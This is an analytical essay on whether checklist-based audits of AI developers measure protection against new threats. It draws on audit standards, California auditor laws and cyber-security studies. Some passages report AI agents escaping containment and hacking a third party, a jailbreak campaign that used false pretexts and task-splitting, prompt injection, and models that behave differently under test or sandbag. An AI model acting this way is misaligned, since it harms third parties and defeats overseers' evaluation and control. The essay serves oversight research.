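# Do checklist-based audits of AI developers measure protection against new threats?

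## How AI developers are audited, and what makes a threat new

In an AI audit, an outside party with access to a developer's unpublished information compares the company's claims, systems and practices with stated criteria. The practice comes from financial accounting and information security, where outside firms have long checked companies against written lists of controls (safeguards such as access limits, network separation and monitoring). Interest in auditing AI developers grew sharply in 2026, after AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. That September, California enacted two laws on AI auditors, and six technology companies pledged at the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

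Most of the criteria auditors use come from experience. After a breach, companies adopt a safeguard against the next one, and the safeguard later becomes an item in a standard. The result of a checklist-based audit depends on whether the company meets each of a list of such items, fixed in advance. The audit can show that a company has adopted the safeguards on the list. People disagree about whether it also shows anything about a novel threat, meaning a risk or attack absent from the incidents and practices behind the criteria. Some hold that standard controls also protect against threats nobody foresaw. Sceptics answer that passing shows little more than agreement with past lessons, and others want audits whose criteria change with the threat.

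### Audits, evaluations, certificates and red teams

People in the field use "audit", "assessment" and "evaluation" loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines each term separately. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers both. In a frontier AI audit, a third party with deep access to non-public information carries out both verification and evaluation. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

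In everyday use, "evaluation" has the narrower meaning of a test of a model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses for capabilities or problematic behaviour. Such a test may show that a model can write working attack code, but it will not show who inside the company can copy the model or whether anyone reads the security alerts at night. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organisation by one component examined in isolation.

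An audit can result in a certificate, which is a certification body's written statement that the organisation it examined conforms to a published standard. Conforming means meeting the written requirements, whether or not that prevents harm. An outsider who sees the certificate learns that the company passed, but usually not how narrowly.

A red team is a group with permission to attack or probe a system to find its weaknesses. Its members start with a goal, such as stealing a particular file or making the model give a particular answer, and choose their own route instead of following a checklist. Success shows that a route existed, while failure shows only that this team did not find one in the time it had. A checklist can also require this kind of testing, with an item such as "the company commissions a penetration test every year". The auditor then confirms that the test took place and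 that the company dealt with the results, but does not repeat the attack.

### A checklist audit, step by step

Suppose a developer promises that, within one working day, it will cut off departing employees' access to the servers that hold its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The company and the auditor first agree on the audit's scope, which is the set of systems, sites and dates it covers. A developer could include the service it sells to customers and leave out the computing cluster where its researchers train and test the next model. Later steps cannot correct this omission, because the auditor collects evidence only on what is in scope.

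They then decide on the criteria. One criterion might be that the company removes access rights promptly when people leave, and the one-day promise is the company's own way of meeting it. To test the promise, the auditor interviews staff, reads the written procedure and draws a sample. If 120 people left during the year, the auditor might pick 25 at random and compare their leaving dates with the access logs. Sampling can miss failures even when everyone knows about the threat. If the company was late in six of the 120 cases, a random sample of 25 will miss all six about 24% of the time.

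The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion and records a finding. In an audit against an ISO standard, a failure to meet a requirement is a minor or major "nonconformity", and the company must correct a major one before it can get the certificate. In a SOC 2 examination, the auditor lists the exceptions and, if they are serious, qualifies the overall opinion. The auditor's report covers the scope, criteria, findings and conclusion. Customers may be able to read it under a confidentiality agreement, but the public mostly sees just a logo on a web page.

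SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), one of the three standards that matter most here, is a type of report that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants devised for companies that handle other people's data. An accounting firm gives an opinion, not a certification, on whether the company's controls provided reasonable assurance that it met its own service commitments. The firm judges the controls by criteria for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically several months to a year. The company drafts the controls itself, and the opinion does not cover how well the controls would withstand a well-funded attacker or how an AI model behaves.

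ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to handle security risk. Its 2022 edition has an annex of 93 reference controls. The organisation chooses among them based on its own risk assessment and justifies every omission in writing. A certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between. It certifies that the management system exists and runs as the standard requires, but not that the organisation has identified the right risks or that nobody can break in.

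ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same design to AI. It requires an organisation to assess its AI systems' risks and impact on people, assign responsibility for the systems, and manage them from design to retirement. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. Here too, auditors assess the management system. A company that followed its documented process can hold the certificate even if its newest model has a dangerous capability that no test has found.

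Both ISO standards require the organisation to keep assessing its risks, and the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 added a control on gathering threat intelligence. Organisations must therefore look for threats that the listed safeguards don't cover. An auditor can confirm that a risk assessment took place, that managers signed it and that action followed. However, a company that copied last year's risk table can satisfy these checks, just like one that thought hard about a new danger.

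### Who audits frontier developers, and under what rules

Accounting firms and certification bodies do the SOC 2 and ISO work. Separate, much younger organisations test the models. They include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do autonomously, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests their biological capabilities. Government bodies also take part. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access like that of employees.

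Most of the specialist work is evaluation, and much of it is not a full audit. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about the circumstances of each test. NPR found that SecureBio wrote in one such disclosure that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

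No law yet in force in the United States requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit. California's two statutes, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require companies to be audited. Mondaq's legal summary, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, describes both laws. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. An audit report must give the scope, the results with supporting documents, the remedies for any deficiencies, the audit's limitations, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI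 risk. If someone sues over harm from a model, a company's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Two details of these laws bear on new threats. First, they define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, so the audit measures conformity. Second, SB 813 directs the state to avoid duplicate work by accepting earlier audits against substantially similar requirements, after an analysis of the gaps. Mondaq names ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 as candidates, so the older lists may well become part of the new regime.

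Most of this builds on SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. Illinois is one of the states that followed California's example, and its SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

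California may catch up. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought forward two deadlines under the two auditor laws. The criteria that verification organisations must meet are now due by 1 May 2027, and the registry by 1 December 2027. The order also commissioned recommendations on several harder questions, including whether the state should require large developers to embed verifiers on site, and whether verifiers should check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments using standards that a verification organisation has judged adequate.

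A state agency and four outside experts answered the order's question in November with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The order had framed the question so that the verifier would decide what counts as adequate, but the report gives much of that decision to the state. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing through training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would turn those standards into testing procedures, assess companies continuously and pass unredacted findings to regulators. Wiblin's sympathetic commentary, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that companies would have to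 prove compliance, rather than evaluators having to prove a breach. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the report also aims to make auditors produce accurate risk assessments instead of "regulatory theater".

The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations. How closely a future California audit would resemble a checklist depends on procedures that verifiers have not yet written. The report also covers only catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives the current legal definition as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage, so the audit would not cover harms outside that definition.

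In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 offers one way to comply. Companies that sign this voluntary code agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company has searched for one and found none. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, also voluntary, is weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

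### Four ways for a threat to be new

Here, a threat is new relative to a checklist, so an attack that researchers have known about for years can still be new to an audit whose criteria predate it. The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 was published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and none of its 93 controls deals specifically with an AI agent that acts against its operator's wishes. Several controls, such as network separation, might still help, though how much probably depends on what is new about the threat.

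The mildest kind of new threat is a new instance of a known attack. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, and the agent carries them out as if the user had given them. A new instance might hide the instructions in calendar invitations instead of web pages. Filtering web pages for suspicious phrases would not stop the calendar version, but limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted material gives some protection against both.

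Attackers can also combine known steps in a new way. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, the operators told the Claude model that they were doing legitimate security testing, divided the intrusion into tasks that each looked harmless, and connected the model to common penetration-testing tools. False pretexts, task-splitting and the tools were all familiar. An auditor who checked the safeguards against each one separately could have passed them all and missed the effect of combining the techniques.

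A new kind of actor or harm is a bigger departure. Security standards mostly address outside intruders, careless staff and the occasional malicious insider. When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment in July 2026 and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, the attacker was the developer's own product and the victim was a third party. A company could have protected its own data well and still been the source of the harm. The problem in such a case starts with the threat model, a description of who or what might cause harm, by what means and with what resources. If the threat model omits the actor, the auditor has no reason to look for controls against it.

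The hardest case is an opponent who adapts to the audit. A human attacker can read a public standard and target what it omits, and an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote, in a statement quoted by NPR, that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Adaptation differs from the other cases because adding an item to the checklist also gives the opponent something new to work around.

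### What it would mean for an audit to measure protection

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of it in 1955, with psychological traits such as intelligence in mind. Nobody can observe these traits directly, so testers must infer them from answers. Protection against an attack that has not happened also has to be inferred. Brundage and colleagues call on auditors to safeguard construct validity in their evaluations. Validity depends on how a result is used, so the same checklist audit can be a very good measure of conformity and a poor measure of protection.

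A calculation with invented figures makes "measure" more exact. Suppose that before an audit, an observer thinks it 50% likely that a developer is protected against some threat. A protected developer passes the audit 95% of the time and otherwise fails because of missing paperwork. How much a pass should change the observer's estimate depends on how often an unprotected developer would also pass.

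Suppose half of developers are protected against a given threat, and 95% of those pass the audit. By Bayes' rule, a developer that passes is protected with a probability equal to the share of all passes that come from protected developers. If the threat is on the checklist and 20% of unprotected developers pass, this probability is (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20), or about 83%. If the threat is not on the checklist, suppose 90% of unprotected developers pass, because almost nothing on the list concerns the protections they lack. The probability is then about 51%.

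| Invented case | Protected developer passes | Unprotected developer passes | Belief in protection after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed threat | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Unlisted threat | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

An audit measures protection, in this sense, to the extent that its result should change a reasonable observer's mind. This depends on the pass rate of protected developers divided by that of unprotected ones, which is 4.75 for the listed threat and about 1.06 for the unlisted one. If the ratio is 1, a pass carries no information. If it is below 1, a pass counts against the developer, which could happen if companies spent money on paperwork instead of protection.

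An observer who already trusts a developer can overlook how little an audit adds. If the threat is not on the list, a pass raises a belief of 80% to only about 81%. Repeating the audit helps little. Five passes in a row would raise a 50% belief to only 57%, even if each were independent of the others, and successive audits against one list are not independent. A failure is informative whether or not the threat is on the list. When a company cannot keep to a list of familiar safeguards, a 50% belief drops to 33% even for the unlisted threat. On these figures, a checklist is better at identifying weak developers than at confirming strong ones.

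The answer depends on the 90% figure, and there are reasons to raise or lower it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Such companies would pass the audit without being protected against the new threat, which supports a high figure. But if network separation, tight access limits and good monitoring stop most attacks, whether or not the checklist names them, then a developer without protection against the new threat will usually lack some of the old safeguards too and fail the audit. In that case, 90% would be much too high.

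## The view that standard controls also protect against threats nobody listed

One argument for this view is that even sophisticated attackers keep exploiting basic vulnerabilities, as Anne W, head of industry assurance at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a 2024 post. The NCSC is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that advises companies and the public. In *Cyber Essentials*, a 2025 NCSC brochure, Chris Ensor describes how GCHQ analysts investigated attacks on several large organisations more than ten years ago. They judged that each attacker was capable but that the techniques were "far from cutting edge", and that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. Those controls became a certification scheme, also called Cyber Essentials, and the basic set has stayed the same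 since 2014.

The argument has three premises. The first is that most new attacks consist largely of ordinary steps. An intruder who finds a new way into a network still has to get an account with more rights, reach other machines and move the data out. The second is that a control acts on a step, whoever takes it. A firewall that blocks remote-desktop connections from the internet blocks them for both a teenager and a foreign intelligence service, even if the rest of the attack is new. The third is that companies put off updates and forget to close old accounts, and a yearly audit makes them keep up safeguards they would otherwise drop. If all three premises are true, a company that passes the audit is better protected even against attacks that aren't on the list.

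Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, reconstruct a real attack that used Black Basta, a type of ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment). The attackers ran malicious code through legitimate Windows tools, created accounts, switched off the built-in virus protection and used remote desktop, then encrypted the servers. Black Basta appeared in 2022, eight years after the Cyber Essentials scheme began. The researchers still judged that secure settings could have blocked the malicious code, limits on user accounts could have prevented the new accounts, and a firewall and a better-protected remote desktop could have kept out the remote connections.

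### An attack with one new step

Suppose an attack has four steps. One is new, and no control addresses it. The other three are ordinary, and each meets a control that stops it with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The attack gets past all three controls with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%. Against a company without the controls, it would succeed every time. If the fourth step had also been ordinary and met a similar control, the attack would have succeeded about 13% of the time, so the novelty raises its chance of success by only nine percentage points. No single control is strong, and most of the protection comes from having several.

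In practice, controls often fail together. An intruder who steals an administrator's password may be able to change the firewall rules, create accounts and turn off the virus scanner. If whatever defeats one control always defeats the other two, three controls protect no better than one, and the attack gets through 60% of the time.

Differences in attackers' skill have a similar but milder effect. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who beat each control 90% of the time, and the other half are amateurs who beat each one 30% of the time. Each control still stops 40% of attempts when tested separately against all attackers. But the experts get past all three controls 73% of the time and the amateurs about 3%, for an average of 38%.

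| Invented case | Attack gets through |
|---|---|
| Four ordinary steps, independent controls | 13% |
| One new step, three ordinary, independent controls | 22% |
| The same, with experts and amateurs mixed | 38% |
| The same, with controls that always fail together | 60% |
| Four new steps | 100% |

An auditor who examined the controls one at a time would find the same 40% in the three middle rows. In the last row, the controls have nothing to act on. People who hold this view can accept that, because they claim only that such attacks are rare.

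### The Cyber Essentials scheme

The five controls are firewalls, secure configuration (changing default passwords, for example), user access control, malware protection and security update management, which means promptly installing vendors' fixes. The British Standards Institution and other bodies helped the government develop the scheme, and some government contracts require the certificate. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an outside assessor verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems, so this level is closer to an audit as defined here. In the year to March 2025, certification bodies issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates.

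Cyber Essentials is designed to stop attacks from the internet by people using publicly known tools. *The reality of cyber risk*, published by IASME, which runs the scheme for the NCSC, calls these "commodity" attacks and describes them as untargeted, mostly automated and opportunistic. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, claims protection against "almost all cyber threats". That may be roughly right by number of attacks, since most are commodity attacks, but it doesn't show that the controls would stop a rare attack by a determined opponent.

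Officials mostly cite insurance data as evidence that the scheme works. NCSC (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. A year later the official figure was 80% fewer claims, and since October 2024 it has been 92%. Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, presented the 92% as proof of the scheme's effect (Clark, in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). According to Anne W, the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification, which IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* names as AIG. Neither the speech nor the brochure gives the number of policies or claims behind the percentage. The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) explains that the 80% figure compares certified organisations with uncertified holders of the same policy.

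Firms that choose to certify may already be more careful than others, so they might have made fewer claims anyway. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, which is less than 1%. Pye Tait Consulting asked current and former certificate holders to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they would have put each control in place without the scheme. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2.

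Those answers are also evidence against the premise that audits keep controls in place. But the evaluators warn that respondents may overestimate what they would have done. One large company told them that Cyber Essentials was the only reason it knew that 500 to 600 computers were near the end of their supported life.

The way firms get the insurance may also distort the comparison. A certified firm with a turnover under £20 million can have £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. Some firms said they already had better cover elsewhere, and they would probably claim on that instead. The uncertified firms in the comparison presumably chose to buy their insurance, which makes them more likely to remember they have it.

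Defenders of the scheme can argue that selection alone would have to be very strong to explain the gap, because if certified firms make 92% fewer claims, uncertified firms claim about twelve times as often. Some firms also certify because a customer tells them to. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and its head of cyber security reports about 80% fewer security incidents. These firms did not select themselves, but there was no comparison group and the company was judging its own policy. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, among 315 organisations that used the scheme to manage risk from suppliers, only 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% could not say.

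A certificate can help insurers predict which customers will claim, even if it only picks out careful companies, so insurers do not need to settle the question of selection. Insurers also try to change their customers' behaviour. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, says that insurers influence customers' security, though it adds that market realities may limit this role.

An audit of an AI developer could be informative in the same way, even if it changed nothing at the company. It would be less informative if the law required every developer to be audited.

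The failure rate, which NCSC puts at 1.1% and falling, is another reason for doubt. If half of all applicants lacked the protection the scheme is supposed to certify, at least 97.8% of them would still have passed, and the certificate would mean very little. The rate may be low because organisations fix their weaknesses before the final verdict. For example, a mock assessment found weak points at Cafcass, the public body that advises English family courts on children's welfare, before it gained its first certificate in 2020. If most applicants do something similar, the low failure rate is a sign of success, but lenient assessors would produce the same figure.

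### What the controls would have stopped

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) also estimated directly which attacks the five controls would stop. It used 200 software and hardware vulnerabilities, drawn at random from the 10,488 that a public catalogue had recorded in the two years before 2015. The researchers studied four small and medium-sized firms, in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality, through interviews and reviews of their systems. Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. Two researchers independently judged what would happen to these if the firm had the five controls in place. By their assessment, the controls would have fully mitigated 95 (69%), partly mitigated 40 (29%) and done nothing about 2.

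The government's evaluation quotes a higher figure, 99%, from a 2015 report by the same group. Badva and colleagues say the controls completely mitigated 131 of the 200 cases in that report, so the 99% must include partial successes.

In 38 of the 40 partial successes, protection depended on a vendor releasing a fix that the firm could then install. Update management also contributed to the overall result more often than any other control. But it can't protect against a flaw that nobody has found, because the vendor has no fix to release. Much of the 69% therefore reflects protection against flaws that were already known. Access control, which can limit the damage from an unknown flaw, contributed least.

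Such and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They considered only remote attacks with commodity tools, and left out malicious insiders, phishing and targeted campaigns. They also assumed that firms would implement the controls almost perfectly, which a certificate does not guarantee. In a University of Strathclyde dissertation, *Mind the security gap*, Cooper (2023) set out to explain high-profile break-ins at organisations that held Cyber Essentials certification at the time.

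Badva and colleagues come closer to testing the carry-over argument because they studied real intrusions, some of which exploited flaws that became public only in 2021. A security company gave them reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of the 45, they drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces the harm back through the steps that led to it, and marked every point where a control could have stopped the attack.

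The 45 trees contained 209 attack pathways. The five controls alone would have blocked 108 of them, or 52%. Another 55 needed a combination of the five controls and additional measures, and 46 needed only additional measures, such as monitoring, staff training or backups. Firewalls and secure configuration were each relevant in 39 incidents, and update management in only 19. This last finding supports the view more than the earlier study does, since a firewall or a secure setting can work against a flaw that nobody has reported.

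Hindsight weakens the method, because the researchers already knew how each attack had unfolded when they decided what would have stopped it. They also saw only successful attacks, and could not allow for an intruder who finds one path closed and tries another. The researchers themselves argue that defenders cannot anticipate every path, and that the scheme should therefore consider measures for recovery as well as prevention. Backups, for example, help a company restore its files however the intruder got in.

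### Financial audits and data breaches

These studies estimate what controls would do if a company had them. Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, instead examines what happened to companies when the ordinary audits of their accounts improved. Auditors have to test the computer systems behind the accounts, including who can get into them, but preventing data breaches is not their main purpose. If better audits also make a company less likely to lose its customers' records, then controls that auditors checked for one reason have also protected against something else.

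Comparing well-audited companies with badly audited ones would be misleading, because well-run companies may hire better auditors. Liu needed a change in audit quality that the companies had not chosen, so she used the first inspections of audit firms by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees auditors. The board inspected different firms at different times, and earlier research had found that its inspections made audits more rigorous. Liu compared clients of auditors already inspected with clients of auditors not yet inspected. She tracked each company-auditor pair over time, so that companies switching to better auditors could not produce the result.

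Her data covered 1,214 breaches at 524 listed companies. After an auditor's first inspection, the yearly likelihood of a breach at its clients fell by 0.4 percentage points, a reduction of about 20%.

Liu also examined whether a breach at one of an auditor's clients was followed by fewer breaches at its other clients, since the auditor might learn from it. She counted only clients in other states, to reduce the chance that they had learned directly from the breached company. Their likelihood of a breach fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 40%, though the effect took at least two years to appear.

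The inspection result is fragile. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the decline began a year before the inspection, which weakens the case that the inspection caused it. Liu suggests that some companies already had reasons to strengthen their controls. The result from auditors' learning points in the same direction without this early decline, but it fits the sceptics' view at least as well, because the audits improved after the auditor had seen a breach.

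Liu's explanation of the carry-over is plausible. In 36 interviews with auditors, regulators and other professionals, she heard that companies find it hard to tighten controls over financial systems without also tightening the rest. Breaches fell more at companies with more integrated systems, as her explanation would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant. Her estimates of 20% and 40% are far below the 92% from the insurance data. The audits and outcomes differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but one would expect such a gap if selection explains much of the insurance figure.

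### How far the protection carries

There is fairly good evidence that standard controls protect against new instances of known attacks. A firewall rule or a limit on user accounts works even if nobody has seen the particular instance before. The main exception is a new software flaw, which update management can't fix until the vendor releases a patch.

The chain argument should apply best to new combinations of known steps. In six of the nine ransomware incidents that Badva and colleagues studied, the five controls alone could have stopped the attack at its earliest stage. Later stages more often required additional measures. None of these studies measured how often controls fail together, so it is unknown whether a real company is closer to the 22% in the invented example or to the 60%.

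There is much less evidence about new kinds of actor or harm. Cyber Essentials is designed to stop attackers who come from the internet. An AI agent that misbehaves on its developer's own network starts behind the firewall and may have a legitimate account. Access limits could still restrain it, and secure configuration might help. Only a quarter of the breaches in Liu's data involved hacking or malware, and better audits reduced the others, such as lost laptops and misuse by insiders, slightly more than they reduced those. This gives some reason to expect that ordinary internal controls would also work on an unfamiliar insider, but an AI agent trying to escape is very different from an employee who loses a laptop.

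None of the studies tested the controls against an attacker who adapts to them. Such and colleagues excluded targeted attacks. The insurance figures come from a free policy that covers only firms with a turnover under £20 million, which are very different from a frontier AI developer whose model weights a foreign state might want. An attacker who finds no gap in the list can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 22% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 70%, and an automated attacker would probably make more than five.

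## The view that a checklist measures agreement with past lessons

Sceptics doubt that passing an audit is good evidence of protection against new threats, though they can accept that a working firewall may stop an attack nobody foresaw. They argue that the items on auditors' lists come from past incidents, and that standards bodies take years to revise the lists while AI capabilities change within months. Companies also learn what auditors look for and work towards it. Sceptics conclude that protected and unprotected companies pass at similar rates, so passing is weak evidence of protection against a threat that isn't on the list. Most of the available evidence is about how companies behave.

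### Old lessons and slow revisions

The five Cyber Essentials controls came from attacks that GCHQ had investigated, and many other security standards have a similar history. Past incidents are a biased sample of what could go wrong because they include only events that happened and somebody noticed, and a young technology has few of them. Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier AI still has no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria, so auditors have to take much of their list from fields with different histories.

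However, a safeguard adopted in response to one threat can also protect against others. Companies first kept backups because disks fail and people delete files by mistake. Backups later became one of the best remedies for ransomware, which hardly existed when companies started keeping them. Checklist items can also be written before an incident happens. SecureBio already tests the biological capabilities of AI models, and Brundage and colleagues want experts to write criteria for emerging risks that existing frameworks barely cover. A checklist's history suggests where its gaps are, but its safeguards may still work against threats in those gaps.

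Brundage and colleagues call the difference in pace between standards and AI a "temporal mismatch". Nine years passed between the 2013 and 2022 editions of ISO/IEC 27001. If drafting takes two years (an invented figure), the newest lesson in the standard is two years old on publication and eleven years old just before the next edition, or six and a half on average. Audit results can age much faster because developers keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

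Standards bodies can reduce the mismatch by writing requirements as general goals, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. A requirement to limit each user's access still applies when some of the users are AI agents. But general goals leave more to the auditor's judgement, and if standards are too flexible, companies can look for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. The objection that checklists go out of date is therefore strongest against precise lists, which different auditors are also most likely to apply in the same way.

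### Working towards the audit

Brundage and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to audits, saying that once a measure becomes a compliance target, people try to improve the measure instead of the outcome it is meant to track.

A company can pass a checklist audit without cheating and still do less work on safeguards that are not on the list. Suppose its security team has 1,000 hours a year and divides them equally between listed and unlisted safeguards. After the company decides to seek a certificate, the team spends 650 hours on listed safeguards, 150 on collecting evidence for the auditor and 200 on unlisted safeguards. The company passes and is better protected against the listed threats, but it has cut its work on unlisted safeguards by more than half. If managers also paid for another 300 hours because of the audit, the team could restore that work.

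Working towards a checklist item does little harm if the item is the protection. A company that installs security updates only to please its auditor has still installed them. The problem is worse for indirect measures, such as the share of staff who have completed training, and most tests of AI models are indirect. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may tune its model to evaluation questions it already knows, or that a model may deliberately underperform to stay below a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging. They want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on evaluation material without the auditor's consent. Evaluators could also add "canary" data, distinctive text that reveals whether a model has trained on the test. These precautions depend on secrecy, so they can't protect a published checklist.

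In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power (1999), an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues that the demands on audits "live uneasily with their operational capabilities". The public may want to know whether an organisation is safe, but the auditor can usually check only its procedures and records. The organisation then produces more of these for the auditor to check. Outsiders are reassured that somebody has looked, but learn little about what worried them. Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, describes university staff who knew that audits of their work tested how easy it was to audit, or how well it matched the performance indicators.

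In the earlier hypothetical calculation, a pass justified raising confidence in protection against an unlisted threat from 50% to 51%. Someone who saw the certificate and became 80% confident would have gained comfort in Power's sense, but almost no knowledge. Power's thesis gives a reason to expect such mistakes, but it is an interpretation of how institutions work and does not measure how often people make them. Its critics include Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, and Power himself published a self-critical account of it in 2022.

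### Security tools in American hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues, in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (2017), tested whether adopting security technology reduces breaches. They combined yearly data on more than 5,000 US hospitals with records of 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. They counted the kinds of security technology each hospital used, including firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and fingerprint scanners. Hospitals that used more kinds were more likely to suffer a breach at the start of the period, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Their risk also rose slightly faster afterwards, although this result is only marginally significant.

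The researchers explain this by distinguishing hospitals that make technology part of their everyday work (substantive adopters) from those that install it mainly to look legitimate to regulators and other outsiders (symbolic adopters).

No database records which group each hospital belongs to, so the researchers used a growth mixture model. It assumes that the data come from hidden groups, each with its own curve, whereas an ordinary statistical model would fit one curve to all the hospitals. Given several years of children's heights, but not their sexes, a growth mixture model could find two typical growth curves and estimate how likely each child is to belong to each group. For the hospitals, the curves described the likelihood of a breach from year to year, and the effect of security tools could differ between the groups. The researchers then examined which kinds of hospital tended to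 belong to which group.

Among the hospitals that Angst and colleagues called symbolic adopters, breach risk rose faster over the years at those with more tools. Among those they called substantive adopters, the number of tools made no significant difference to the trend. In their model, the gap in breach risk between the two groups was about 38 percentage points by 2013 for hospitals with an average number of tools. They describe the tools as effective for substantive adopters, but they estimate that breaches in that group levelled off rather than fell.

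It is uncertain whether the labels "symbolic" and "substantive" fit the hospitals. The model sorted hospitals by their breach records, so the sorting itself produces part of the difference between the groups' records, and the researchers did not directly measure how each hospital used its tools. The hospitals' other characteristics give the labels some independent support. The researchers had predicted that seven of these, such as being older, smaller or run for profit, would go with symbolic adoption. Six did, but teaching hospitals were more often substantive adopters.

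The 938 breaches also represent fewer than 938 separate incidents, because the researchers counted a parent health system's breach once for every member hospital. Only about 2% of hospitals had a breach in 2013, so if the model is right about that year, the symbolic group can contain only about one hospital in twenty. Hospitals with more tools may simply notice more breaches. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one in ten is ever discovered.

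An auditor who only confirmed that each tool was present would collect much the same information as these researchers did, and in their data a higher count did not mean fewer breaches. A good auditor also checks whether staff use the tools. Corey Angst similarly says of hospitals that new technology has to come with training and changes in procedure (*Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, Roddel, 2018).

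### Hospital accreditation and patients' deaths

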